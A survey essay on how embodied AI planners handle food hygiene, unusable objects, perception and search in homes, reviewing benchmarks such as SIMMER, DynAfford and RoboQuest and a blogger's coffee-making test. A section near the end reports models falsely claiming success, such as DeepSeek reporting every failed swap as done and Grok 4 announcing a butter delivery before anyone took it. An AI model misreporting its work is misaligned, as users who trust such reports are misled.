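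The checking prompt names specific mistakes to look for. One is using "the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables without cleaning", which is the mistake in the paper's main example. Others are touching ready-to-eat food after unwashed fruit and serving uncooked eggs. The self-review checklist covers raw meat, hand-washing and unwashed vegetables, and the added examples show latent failures. A model with no knowledge of food hygiene could follow any of these hints, just as Borro and colleagues' agent could follow the reminder about the faucet.

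The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4 had already learned the rules but did not treat hygiene as part of the task until the prompt mentioned it. It drafted many of SIMMER's definitions, though people then corrected them, and it must have seen plenty of food safety advice in training. However, a prompt that had it track the state of the kitchen without mentioning hazards left latent failures unchanged. If the model had only needed time to think, tracking every object's state should have helped it notice the dirty board.

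A prompt that asked only for a check on food safety, with no examples, would be a fairer test. Counting failures involving dirty eggshells separately would also be fairer, since none of the prompt's questions mention washing them. If the checking prompt also reduced those failures, the rule about washing must have come from the model. Lu and colleagues do not report results in this detail.

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed hazards in simulated AI2-THOR kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the agent is about to wash a knife. They tested each of 11 models both as a judge, which had to identify any hazard in a scene, and as a planner, which had to choose the next action in a household task and deal with hazards as it met them.

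With a text description of the scene as well as the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards as a judge but fixed only 60.1% as a planner. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the figures were 57.2% and 19.7%. When the models didn't fix a hazard, they mostly continued with the task, even though the planner's prompt told them to deal with hazards and included a worked example of another type.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then passed the judge's answer to the planner. This raised the share of hazards fixed for eight of the nine open models, including Qwen 3 VL 32B, which rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. The judge was a copy of the same model, so the planner received no facts that the model lacked. The share of misused appliances fixed rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but Qwen 3 VL 32B became worse at dealing with fire hazards and unsanitary objects.

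Some of the models' apparent knowledge may be caution. As judges, nearly all of them reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. The scores above do not come only from saying yes to everything, because the model also had to describe the right hazard. But a household robot with this habit would waste a lot of time, and SIMMER has no matched set of hazard-free dishes that would reveal it. SIMMER's rules catch only some cases of needless caution, such as washing a clean plate, which is an immediate failure because washing requires a dirty object.

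### Washing eggs

Some of SIMMER's rules are less widely accepted than the one about raw chicken. All its eggs start out dirty, so a plan that uses one without washing it has a latent failure. Lu and colleagues write that food safety norms require washing dirty eggshells before cracking them.

Official advice on washing eggs differs between countries. *Shell Eggs from Farm to Table*, an older leaflet from the US Department of Agriculture, advises consumers not to wash eggs, because the shell's pores can draw in the wash water and contaminate the egg. According to a more recent handout from the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR, 2026), shop-bought eggs don't need washing because US packers must already have washed them.

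The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Egg Washing* also advises against washing, and producers there are not allowed to wash hen eggs sold in shops. It warns that a dirty shell can contaminate other food when the cook cracks the egg, but it recommends keeping eggs clean on the farm instead of washing them.

Advice elsewhere is closer to SIMMER's rule. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety says eggs generally don't need washing, but that soiled ones can be washed if they are used immediately. Taiwan News quotes an expert who recommends washing eggs just before cooking. The same article cites a Taiwanese survey of 616 people in which 42% did not wash their eggs first.

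SIMMER's rule therefore makes sense for an egg with visible dirt, but not for the ordinary eggs in most American or Irish fridges. A planner that followed the US advice would fail the audit. The paper does not report how many latent failures came from unwashed eggs, and many baking recipes use eggs, so the effect on the scores could be large or small. Rerunning the checker with clean eggs would measure it.

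The rules about contaminated surfaces are better supported. The USDA leaflet advises against washing eggs, but it recommends washing utensils and work areas with hot, soapy water before and after they touch eggs.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published SIMMER results for models released since March 2026, but newer models have become better planners in general. In October 2026, Huang, Zhao and colleagues gave ten vision-language models 157 planning tasks, including household chores, navigation and science procedures (*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*). OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%, and the two weakest models, both open versions of Qwen, 19.1%.

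These tasks count as complete when every condition in the goal holds at the end. A planner that heats the food but leaves it in the microwave would therefore fail. Contamination would not count against a planner unless the goal mentioned it, so the scores do not show whether the newer models still produce SIMMER's latent failures.

The closest recent test, *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has 624 household tasks in which a two-handed robot must use a log of earlier contacts to work out what is contaminated. In one example, the left gripper touches a dirty tray and then a spoon. Washing both grippers leaves the spoon contaminated, so when the spoon unexpectedly touches the right gripper, the robot must clean or replace that gripper's contact pad before handling fruit.

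The test gives every planner the hygiene rules, including how contamination spreads and what removes it. Missing knowledge of hygiene should therefore matter much less than in SIMMER, and poor tracking should matter more. The test also penalises unnecessary cleaning, because a plan gets full marks only if it is safe and uses the least possible water, supplies and time, ranked by the user's priorities. Some tasks come in pairs that differ only in the contact log. In some pairs this difference changes which plan is best, and in others the best plan stays the same.

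Of the seven planners, Chen and colleagues' own handled the most tasks safely (94.4%) and the most at the lowest cost (90.4%). It uses a language model only to interpret the request. Ordinary software then reconstructs what is contaminated, and a solver works out the schedule. The researchers designed the system around their own benchmark's rules, which gave it an advantage it would not have in a real kitchen, where a robot would also have to notice each contact for itself.

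## Judging from images whether an object can be used

In SIMMER and HygieneRoboBench, the planner receives the state of the kitchen as text. A robot in a home has to infer it from camera images, and the instruction rarely helps. Someone who asks for the cloth to go in the drawer won't add that it should be clean, so a robot can follow the instruction exactly and still put away a dirty cloth.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a benchmark called DynAfford around such cases. (This is Pei-An Chen of National Taiwan University, not the Chen of HygieneRoboBench.)

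### The same instructions with an object in the wrong state

DynAfford covers 57 kitchens and bathrooms in the AI2-THOR simulator and six types of chore, which involve picking up, placing, cleaning, heating, cooling and stacking things. It has 2,628 demonstrations for training. The final test has another 451 demonstrations with 2,076 written instructions, just under half of which are for rooms that do not appear in the training data.

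In the altered episodes, an object starts in a state that makes it unusable, and the instruction doesn't mention this. A microwave may be occupied, a pan or plate may already have been used, or a cloth may be dirty. A few episodes have two such objects. The goal conditions include the unstated requirement. In a stacking task, for example, the mug or plate must be clean and every door must be closed at the end. A robot can put food on a dirty plate, but it then fails the task.

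The other episodes have no such problem, and can be used to check whether a remedy causes needless waiting or washing. Unlike those in CORE-100, they are not exact pairs: the test has 716 unaltered instructions and 1,360 altered ones, with a different mix of objects. None of the altered tasks in the new rooms involves a dirty cloth, so the drawer example occurs only in rooms that the systems could have trained on.

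### How far the existing planners fell

Chen and colleagues tested five systems. MOCA, FILM and CAPEAM, from 2021 to 2023, learned household tasks from demonstrations, while SayCan and LLM-Planner use a large language model to choose the steps. CAPEAM received the correct subgoals, and SayCan received a correct list of what was visible. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed, along with the results for ADAPT, the researchers' own remedy:

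| System | Familiar rooms, unaltered | Familiar rooms, altered | New rooms, unaltered | New rooms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLM-Planner | 4.2% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| MOCA | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FILM | 13.6% | 0.1% | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| CAPEAM | 37.9% | 2.2% | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 10.7% | 3.1% | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.3% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 3.7% |
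| CAPEAM with ADAPT, GPT-4o as judge | 35.0% | 2.4% | 37.3% | 1.4% |

CAPEAM's fall from 37.1% to 1.4% is far too large for the different mix of objects to explain. The results for SayCan, LLM-Planner and MOCA show little, because these systems failed nearly every task even when nothing was wrong.

CAPEAM's failures went beyond forgetting to wash things. In the new rooms, the share of individual goal conditions it met fell from 59% to 18%, so it must often have got stuck well before the end. When instructed to microwave an egg and put it on the countertop, for example, it tried to open a microwave that was in use, and the action failed. It then turned right and left repeatedly until the episode ended after 797 steps, although the microwave had become free in the meantime. The failed action gave it feedback, but it had no memory of what it had been trying to do.

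### Check the object, repair the problem, resume

ADAPT is an add-on that leaves the planner unchanged. Before the robot carries out a step involving certain objects, such as a microwave or a cloth, a vision-language model checks whether the object is visible. A second model then judges whether the object is usable, based on three pictures shown side by side: the object in a usable state, the object in an unusable state, and the robot's current view. A text prompt explains the two reference pictures and asks about the third.

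If the object is unusable, ADAPT pauses the planned step. It prompts a large language model for what to do next, giving it the current view, the problem, and a list of the robot's possible actions. If a microwave is occupied, the robot waits and checks it periodically. If a cloth is dirty, the robot puts down whatever it is carrying and washes the cloth. The robot then resumes the paused step. In the egg task, CAPEAM with ADAPT waited for the microwave and finished in 206 steps.

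Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on images from replayed demonstrations, labelled usable or unusable. It was right 75.4% of the time overall, 95.6% for microwaves and 90.4% for pans, and beat commercial models, including GPT-4o, by more than 10% on average. Its advantage was smaller for mugs and cloths, which take up less of the picture or change shape.

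GPT-4o was also the weaker judge in the chores. With GPT-4o as the judge, CAPEAM completed no more altered tasks in new rooms than without ADAPT. But GPT-4o had no training on how this simulator draws a dirty plate or a busy microwave, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model sees better in general. A judge trained on AI2-THOR's simulated dirt may not recognise a coffee stain in a real kitchen, although fine-tuning on more varied household images might help.

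### What ADAPT gained

The largest gain that Chen and colleagues report is a 73.2% relative improvement in FILM's success rate in new rooms. In absolute terms, the rate rose from 9.3% to 16.2%, or 6.8 percentage points. This average covers both kinds of episode, and the separate rates imply the following numbers of completed tasks:

| New rooms | FILM | FILM with ADAPT | CAPEAM | CAPEAM with ADAPT |
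|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered (493 tasks) | 9 | 53 | 7 | 18 |
| Unaltered (502 tasks) | 84 | 108 | 186 | 192 |

On the altered tasks alone, FILM did about six times as well with ADAPT, a much larger relative gain than 73.2%, but it still failed 440 of 493. More than a third of its extra successes came from tasks where ADAPT had nothing to repair, so something else must have helped. One possibility is a component for reading instructions that the researchers added to FILM, if the version without ADAPT lacked it.

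ADAPT seems to do little harm when nothing is wrong. On unaltered tasks, CAPEAM did slightly better with it in both sets of rooms. FILM lost 2.8 points in familiar rooms, but that is only 6 tasks out of 214. ADAPT can still be applied when it isn't needed. In one unaltered task, the robot had to cook a potato, and the microwave was only half in view. ADAPT classed the microwave as invisible, mistook a dishwasher for it, judged the dishwasher to be unavailable, and waited for it.

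Chores also took longer with ADAPT, averaging 211 seconds instead of 73. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to waiting and cleaning, but the number of steps rose only from 358 to 371, so unless the waiting steps were much longer than the others, most of the extra time has another cause. Starting up the models took 33 seconds.

### A list of troublesome objects

ADAPT's main weakness is that it runs only for types of object that people have already marked as liable to be unusable. The idea that a cloth might be dirty therefore came from Chen and colleagues, and the model only had to check whether it was. Nothing would prompt the robot to check, for example, whether a sink is full of dishes before filling a kettle there. DynAfford has only three kinds of fault, and ADAPT's judge was trained on all three, so the benchmark cannot show how ADAPT would handle a new one.

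A more general check would cover every action. Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, trained a model to predict from an image whether a given action will succeed. Expert demonstrations contain few failures, so they had a model try random actions in the simulator to generate more. Such a check needs no list of objects and could catch an occupied microwave. It would miss the dirty cloth, because the robot can put a dirty cloth in a drawer and would need to know what people want from a drawer to see the problem.

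### Asking about the conditions in a planning file

Two years before ADAPT, *DKPrompt* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) took its questions from a different source, a file that lists each action's preconditions and effects. Fast Downward, the standard planning program, uses the same file to make the robot's plan. Before an action, DKPrompt turns the preconditions into questions such as "Is cabinet open?" and sends them to a vision-language model with the camera image. After the action, it does the same with the effects. The model answers yes, no or skip. A "no" changes the program's record of the home, and the program then makes a new plan. A "skip" leaves the record unchanged.

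One of the five tasks is to boil water in a microwave. The plan has 12 steps: the robot takes an empty cup out of a closed cabinet, fills the sink, fills the cup from the sink, puts the cup in the microwave, closes the door and heats the water. In the OmniGibson simulator, actions fail at random. Half of all attempts to grasp something fail, for example, and the faucet fails to open one time in ten. The camera covers only some of the conditions:

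| Condition | Where DKPrompt gets the answer |
|---|---|
| The sink is in view, the cup is inside the microwave, the microwave is closed | The vision-language model |
| The cup is in the robot's hand, the hand is empty | The simulator's true state |
| The sink supplies water, the cup contains water, the microwave is on | Assumed true |

The planning file therefore already includes the fact that a sink supplies water, so the vision-language model doesn't have to supply it. The file also requires the cup to contain water before heating, but DKPrompt never checks this. The simulator leaves the cup partly empty in 5% of attempts to fill it, and the robot would put such a cup in the microwave without detecting the problem.

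| Method | Boiled the water | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model writes the plan | 1 of 20 | 2.2% |
| Planning program without images | 5 of 35 | 17.1% |
| Planning program, asking whether each action is possible and whether it worked | 8 of 20 | 54.0% |
| DKPrompt with GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 66.5% |
| DKPrompt with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 of 20 | 44.0% |
| DKPrompt with Claude 3 Opus | 5 of 20 | 33.9% |

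Looking at the result of each action clearly helps. Whether specific questions beat general ones is less certain, since 12 of 18 and 8 of 20 could easily differ by chance, but the averages also favor specific questions. Checking only effects averaged 53.0%, compared with 41.5% for checking only preconditions. That makes sense in a test where most of the problems come from the robot's own failed actions.

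DKPrompt would probably do badly on DynAfford's faults. Its file doesn't require the cup to be clean or the microwave to be empty, so the model would never get a question about either. Someone could add those conditions, as Chen and colleagues chose the objects that ADAPT checks. In both systems, people decide in advance what the model should look for.

The same group has since addressed poor camera views, which also caused ADAPT's mistake with the dishwasher. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) put each question to a vision-language model in five wordings. If the answers disagree, or the model's output indicates that the view is insufficient, the model suggests a direction, and the robot moves and looks again. In 100 trials on a real robot with tasks such as cutting a lemon, this system succeeded in 88. OK-Robot, which also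 uses a vision-language model but doesn't seek better views, succeeded in 76, and the method of Ding and colleagues in 69. At least one unexpected event occurred in 72 of the trials, so the robot usually had to do more than follow its first plan.

### Failures of sight and failures of knowledge

A robot that puts a dirty cloth in a drawer may not have seen the dirt, or it may have seen it and not treated it as a problem. One way to find out is to give the planner the true state. Chen and colleagues did this with a hand-written rule that reads the state from the simulator, and compared it with versions of ADAPT:

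| CAPEAM on altered tasks in new rooms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Alone | 6.2% |
| With ADAPT, judge without fine-tuning or reference pictures | 6.2% |
| With ADAPT, judge with reference pictures but no fine-tuning | 16.1% |
| With full ADAPT | 27.7% |
| With the rule that reads the true state | 46.2% |

These rates are much higher than the 1.4% and 3.7% in the main results. They may come from a smaller set of tasks, since 4, 18 and 30 successes out of 65 give exactly the figures for CAPEAM alone, with ADAPT and with the rule. The order of the results is still informative. A judge that saw only the current view did not help, so telling a usable object from an unusable one was an obstacle.

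Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reading the state from images, not planning. This is slightly overstated, because the rule replaces more than the robot's perception. It may also choose the repair more reliably than a language model does, and it still failed more than half the tasks.

SafetyALFRED is a better test because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues ran the same models on the same kitchens with and without a text description of the visible objects and their states. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for each type of hazard, first as a judge and then as a planner:

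| Hazard | Identified, image only | Identified, with description | Fixed, image only | Fixed, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 29% | 100% | 14% | 93% |
| Fire | 100% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Property damage | 21% | 86% | 7% | 36% |
| Falls and trips | 29% | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Spoiled food | 50% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsanitary objects | 86% | 93% | 36% | 29% |
| Average | 53% | 93% | 33% | 60% |

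Appliance misuse seems to come from not seeing the hazard, since the description fixed nearly all of these cases. Unsanitary objects, the closest category here to a dirty cloth, seem to be a different problem. Gemini identified most of them from the image, but as a planner it left most of them alone, and the description didn't help. Fire hazards don't fit either pattern neatly. Gemini identified all of them from the image when asked, but as a planner it usually acted only when the text also mentioned the stove. These results are rough because Gemini was tested on only 100 examples across all the hazards.

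Sight mattered less to planning for the open models. Qwen 3 VL 32B fixed 10% of hazards from images alone and about twice as many with the description. When there was no hazard, it chose the expected next action about 81% of the time with the description, so it could plan but seldom dealt with hazards as it planned.

This suggests another reason ADAPT works. It interrupts the planner and asks one question about one object, which would help both a model that can't see the problem and one that sees it but doesn't act on it. ADAPT's results don't show how much each effect contributed. Running DynAfford's altered tasks with the same question, but with the object's true state given in text instead of a picture, would separate the two effects.

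### Planning with no need to see

In *TaskGround*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models without images. Their test, FullHome, gives the model a complete text description of the home and an everyday request. In one example, a grandmother says that rain is coming into the office and asks the robot to get her cup and the small table ready there. The robot should close the window, wipe the table, wash the dirty cup and put it on the table, but she doesn't mention the window or washing the cup.

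In the VirtualHome tasks that count only the final state, GPT-4o succeeded 8.0% of the time and GPT-5 45.5%. GPT-5 met 78% of the individual conditions, so it often missed only part of what the person wanted. Poor vision cannot be the cause, since the description listed every object's state. But the failures may not all come from missing knowledge, because the model also had to find a few relevant objects in a very long description and write a plan that would run.

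A three-stage method raised the two rates to 49.0% and 73.5%. The model selects the relevant objects, then lists the goals in order, and ordinary software turns the goals into actions. The software also adds goals from fixed household rules, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. These rules account for part of the gain, so people again supplied some of the missing conditions.

### Evidence from newer models

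GPT-4o, a 2024 model, recognized object states better than chance but unreliably. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tested it on 404 pairs of frames from real first-person videos that differ only in an object's state, such as a closed and an open cabinet. GPT-4o chose the correct one of two descriptions for a picture 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For only 11% of the pairs, it answered all five questions correctly.

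In most wrong answers, the model chose the same description for both pictures. When Ukai and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, to give a different answer for each picture, it got 74% of the pairs right. So the model had often detected the difference but still answered wrongly. That would help explain why ADAPT's judge needed reference pictures to compare with the current view.

In *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026), a newer general model, GPT-5.4, was also less accurate than a specialised one. It judged from images whether objects could be opened, stacked and so on with 81% accuracy, compared with 98% for a model trained for the task. Telling GPT-5.4 to reason step by step lowered its score slightly, to 78%. The specialised model had trained on other images from the same dataset, which gave it the same kind of advantage as ADAPT's judge. The test also covers only what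 objects generally allow, not whether they are dirty or occupied at the time.

Two other papers from 2026 disagree about whether perception is the main problem. *AgentVQA* (2026) traces most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors to misreading the image, before any planning begins. In games, 71% of the errors it analysed came from misreading the state of the game. *HumanCLAW* (2026), in which nine models control a simulated body, reports that perception "is not the bottleneck". Not noticing a visible target accounts for 23% of failures, and more come from misjudging where the body is, such as sitting down where there is no chair.

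Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the work the model does. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), ordinary software enforces the preconditions. Errors in recording the scene caused failures in 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, and another 1.0% failed later. When a Qwen model chose the actions directly, it recorded the scene wrongly in 39.8% of the tasks and missed the goal in another 48.8%. *UniPlan* (2026) also leaves the planning to a program, and its most common failure, in 7.5% of cases, occurs when a model recognises the right objects but misreads their states.

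Better vision is the obvious next step for systems like these. A planner that has to identify the conditions itself needs more than better vision, because it could correctly detect that a cloth is dirty and still put it in the drawer.

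## Making coffee in an unfamiliar home

A robot in an unfamiliar home has to find an object before it can judge whether the object is usable. In late 2025 a London blogger called Phil read a Reddit comment that robots still couldn't go into a new house and make a coffee, and wondered whether a language model could do it with a person as its body. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the free model on Phil's phone, gave simple instructions such as "push that button". Phil took photographs, followed the instructions, and asked for clarification when one was too vague.

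### Finding the kitchen

Claude first asked where the kitchen was, and Phil replied that Claude had to work that out. Claude sent him down the hallway to a ceiling light, where the next photograph showed four doorways. It chose the one where it saw what looked like a washing machine. Phil thinks this was a lab coat hanging on a door, though one commenter argues that it was the fridge and that Phil went through the wrong doorway. The doorway he took led to the living room, which Claude called a bedroom. Claude then tried the bathroom and an actual bedroom.

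Claude's next instruction didn't fit with what it had said earlier about the doors. Phil interpreted it generously, walked a few steps past the light and took another photograph, which showed an opening on the right. Claude correctly guessed that the kitchen was there. A person would probably have found the kitchen sooner, because Phil had walked past its door on the way to the living room and could have noticed it without turning to look.

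### Kettle, coffee and stove

Claude reported a kettle in the first photograph of the kitchen, but the photograph didn't show one. It later identified a saucepan by the dish rack as an electric kettle and a Thermos mug as a French press. On the food shelf it chose a jar of cocoa powder next to a jar of instant coffee. Claude caught this mistake itself, because it had asked for a photograph of the jar before going on. It recognised the cocoa, asked for another view of the shelf and found the coffee.

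When they resumed a few days later, Claude told Phil to fill the kettle at the sink and switch it on. Nobody had to remind it that a sink supplies water. Phil then sent a photograph of the saucepan and asked whether it was the kettle. Claude said it was not and asked for another photograph of the dish rack. The sun's glare spoiled that picture, and Claude mistook the glare for steam. It then suggested that there might be no kettle and that the saucepan would do. The kettle was on a counter that none of the photographs had shown.

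Claude told Phil to push the stove knob in, turn it and listen for clicking. Gas came out but did not light. Claude correctly told him to turn it off immediately, but then wrongly decided that the stove needed a lighter or matches. It had an ignition button, which the cook presses while holding the knob in. Phil happened to have a lighter in a drawer. Claude also gave directions for the back right burner while the pan was on the front right one, and never noticed, so Phil moved the pan. The water boiled and made a drinkable cup of instant coffee.

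### Why knowing about kettles was not enough

Phil concluded that Claude preferred to solve problems with things it had already seen, a tendency he summed up as "if I haven't seen it, it doesn't exist". It tried the doors in the photographs before looking for others, and it used the saucepan instead of searching for a kettle. It never asked for a few wide shots of the kitchen.

Claude did expect a kitchen to contain a kettle, since it kept reporting one where there was none. But that expectation would have helped only if it had prompted Claude to ask for photographs of the other counters. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of British kitchens have a kettle and that the photographs covered two thirds of the places where it was equally likely to stand. If they showed no kettle, there would still be about an 86% chance that the kitchen had one somewhere else.

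```
P(kettle exists but not seen yet) = 0.95 × 1/3 = 0.32
P(no kettle)                      = 0.05

P(kettle exists, given none seen) = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.05) = 0.86
```

Given these numbers, it is still likely that the home has a kettle, and asking for another photograph takes one message. The saucepan was a reasonable fallback, but Claude turned to it too early.

Poor vision explains only part of this behaviour. While Claude mistook the saucepan for a kettle, it had no reason to search the other counters. But it gave up on the kettle after it had recognised the saucepan.

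### Other homes and newer models

Several commenters tried the experiment at home with other models:

| Model | Reported result | The home |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Made coffee with no real mistakes | Smaller and tidier than the London flat |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Did worse; the commenter stopped early | Same home as Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5.5 | Made coffee in about six minutes, with one omission | Kitchen next to the entrance |
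| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | Both failed | Had an espresso machine |

GPT-5.5 did not mention that the kettle had to be open before the tap was turned on. The filling rule includes this precondition as `lid_open(kettle)`, but few adults would mention it to each other. The model added the missing step when the commenter asked how to get the water in. It also looked for cups in the wrong place, although it had already seen the right cabinet.

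The commenter who tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 found that both models had much better vision than Sonnet 4.5 but still reasoned badly. In one case, the espresso machine would not turn on because the model had repeatedly pointed to the wrong button. The model suggested reporting the machine as broken to its owner, who was the person taking the photographs.

A successful run shows that a model can guide someone through making coffee in at least one home. These runs can't rank the models, because the homes, the equipment and the patience of the people all differed. A person did all the gripping and pouring, so the runs don't show whether a robot could have carried out the instructions.

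One commenter tried to estimate Sonnet 4.5's reliability. By this commenter's count, Claude made three mistakes in the London flat that it could not have recovered from without help, on a task that would take an experienced person about seven minutes:

```
mistake rate = 3 / 7 = 0.43 per minute

task length at which half of attempts succeed = ln 2 / 0.43 = 1.6 minutes
```

The 95% confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. The method assumes that mistakes occur at a constant rate, and one of the three mistakes, identifying what may have been salt as milk bottles, is doubtful. A single success is also weak evidence, because under the same formula a model that succeeds half the time on three-minute tasks would get through a seven-minute task without a serious mistake about one time in five.

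Nobody tested a person as the guide. A commenter who gives technical support for industrial equipment expected a moderately skilled person to beat Claude, but by less than people might think. The commenter once took 20 minutes to discover that a customer's network cable was missing, after asking only whether the cables were properly connected. Some of Claude's mistakes may come from the difficulty of directing someone from still photographs.

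### People and models steering the same robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, compared language models with people. Six models controlled a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot has a camera, a map and a tray but no arms, so the test leaves out gripping. At each step the model chooses one action, such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message.

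The tasks are all parts of delivering butter, and each model tried each task five times. Three people steered the robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
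| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in several short drives | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, 40%, against 95% for people. Five runs per task in one building are too few to rank it above Claude Opus 4.1 (37%), but the gap between models and people is too large to be chance.

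Every model failed all five runs of a test that required noticing an absent user. The robot had to bring butter to a user who had left the spot marked on the map, then ask or look elsewhere. The models surely had the information that people leave their desks, but they treated the unseen user as present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite error when it treated a kettle it hadn't seen as missing, and another look would have settled both cases.

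The butter package shows a different problem, one of movement rather than inference. Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag, but it turned too far while trying to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up.

In early tests, models also sent the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. The models seem to have lacked this fact about the robot's body or failed to use it. But they still often mistook stairs for ramps or other surfaces. One model drove the robot over the edge while approaching stairs to photograph them as a warning. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every physical limitation of a more complex robot.

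Andon Labs does not appear to have rerun the test with models from 2026.

### Cupboards that models saw and left shut

A larger test from October 2026 comes closer to Phil's diagnosis. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had six models control a one-armed mobile robot in simulated kitchens. (Renhang Liu of Nanyang Technological University is not the Liu who tested models on the colours of objects.) The instructions left out something the robot had to discover, such as where an object was or how a box opened. The robot pressed a button when it had finished. Each model attempted 50 versions of ten tasks.

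Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 23.8%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 23.2%. In the task of finding several objects in closed storage places, Argon succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts and Astra in none. Liu and colleagues then traced the failures of three models to their causes:

| Cause of failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked for the necessary information | 39% | 38% | 41% |
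| Had the information but decided wrongly | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Chose the right action but carried it out badly | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Disturbed something else in the process | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Often the model never opened the drawer, cabinet or box that held the object, although it had usually seen the container, typically in five or more camera images. Containers that the model never saw account for only 1% to 3% of failures. In the London flat, no photograph showed the kettle, but in both cases the model stopped searching too early.

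Two further results suggest that movement was not the main obstacle. When Liu and colleagues gave the three models the hidden information and tested each skill separately, the models succeeded 72% to 81% of the time. Hiding objects lowered success by 8 to 10 percentage points, and all the additional failures came from information that the models never looked for. Some of these failures may reflect slowness, because each attempt allowed only 200 decisions. Reaching that limit accounted for 19% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 8% of Astra's and 1% of Opus 5.5's.

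Everyday knowledge can make a search much shorter. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CMAR-search*, had a language model sort the furniture in a home into areas by purpose, such as food storage. To find a sugar jar, the model picks the likeliest area, and ordinary software then checks every container there. The simulator told the robot what each visible object was, so poor sight played no part. These are some of the results from 175 searches in seven homes:

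| How the robot chose where to look | Found the object | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.1% | 32.9 m |
| Language model with an unsorted description of the home | 86.3% | 18.5 m |
| MoMa-LLM, an earlier method that groups objects by room | 97.7% | 18.2 m |
| CMAR-search | 98.9% | 9.8 m |

The random searcher had no knowledge of kitchens but found more objects than the language model with the unsorted description, though it travelled much further. This suggests that knowledge mainly saves effort, while finding the object depends more on continuing to look. In partly explored homes, MoMa-LLM found 66.0% of new objects, compared with 94.6% for CMAR-search. In some of its failures, MoMa-LLM stopped after concluding that it couldn't reach the object, much as Claude gave up on the kettle.

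Liao and colleagues also tried both methods on a real robot in two rooms, with ten searches of an unexplored home. Both methods found everything, but the robot travelled 8.3 metres on average with CMAR-search and 12.6 with MoMa-LLM.

A simpler remedy is to look around first. *AgentSpec* (2026) compares two runs of a household task. An agent that went straight to the nearby drawers never found the object, while one that first turned on the spot to see the whole room succeeded. *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026) lets its planner choose to search for a type of room it hasn't found yet, guided by an estimated floor plan. Claude could have used both methods in the hallway.

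### False reports of success

A model that stops too early may also report that it has finished. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to control a robot in a simulated two-room home. The robot first put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then had to swap the mug and the cube. The simulator described the surroundings in text, so the experiment doesn't test sight either.

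Three of the four models did the first task reliably, while Qwen3 Coder succeeded 80% of the time. The swap was harder because the robot could hold only one object and needed a temporary place for the other. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in all 16 attempts, DeepSeek V3.1 in 76% of 306, Qwen3 Coder in 66% of 320 and GPT-4.1 in 44% of 81. DeepSeek reported success every time, including in the roughly 75 attempts that failed. Some attempts failed because a model reported that it had already done the swap and did not start. The objects began in the same places in every trial, so even hundreds of trials provide little evidence about other homes.

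Shaji and colleagues blame some failed actions on missing knowledge of affordances. When told to put all the objects away on the shelf, many models tried to pick up a large television. They more likely took "all" literally than lacked the knowledge that people don't tidy away their televisions. The mistake did no harm, because the robot couldn't lift the television and went on to put the other things away.

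False reports matter more in a real home, because a person who trusts them won't check. In Butter-Bench, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and left for its charger six seconds later, before anybody could take the butter. People also failed that task a third of the time, so the messaging system may cause part of the difficulty.

### When the plan is right and the robot still fails

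Physical robots often fail to carry out good plans because of errors in perception or movement. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a service robot received ten tasks in a laboratory copy of a competition arena. All ten plans were valid, but the robot completed only six of the tasks. In the failures the paper describes, the robot didn't recognise an object, didn't identify a person, or drifted from its intended position.

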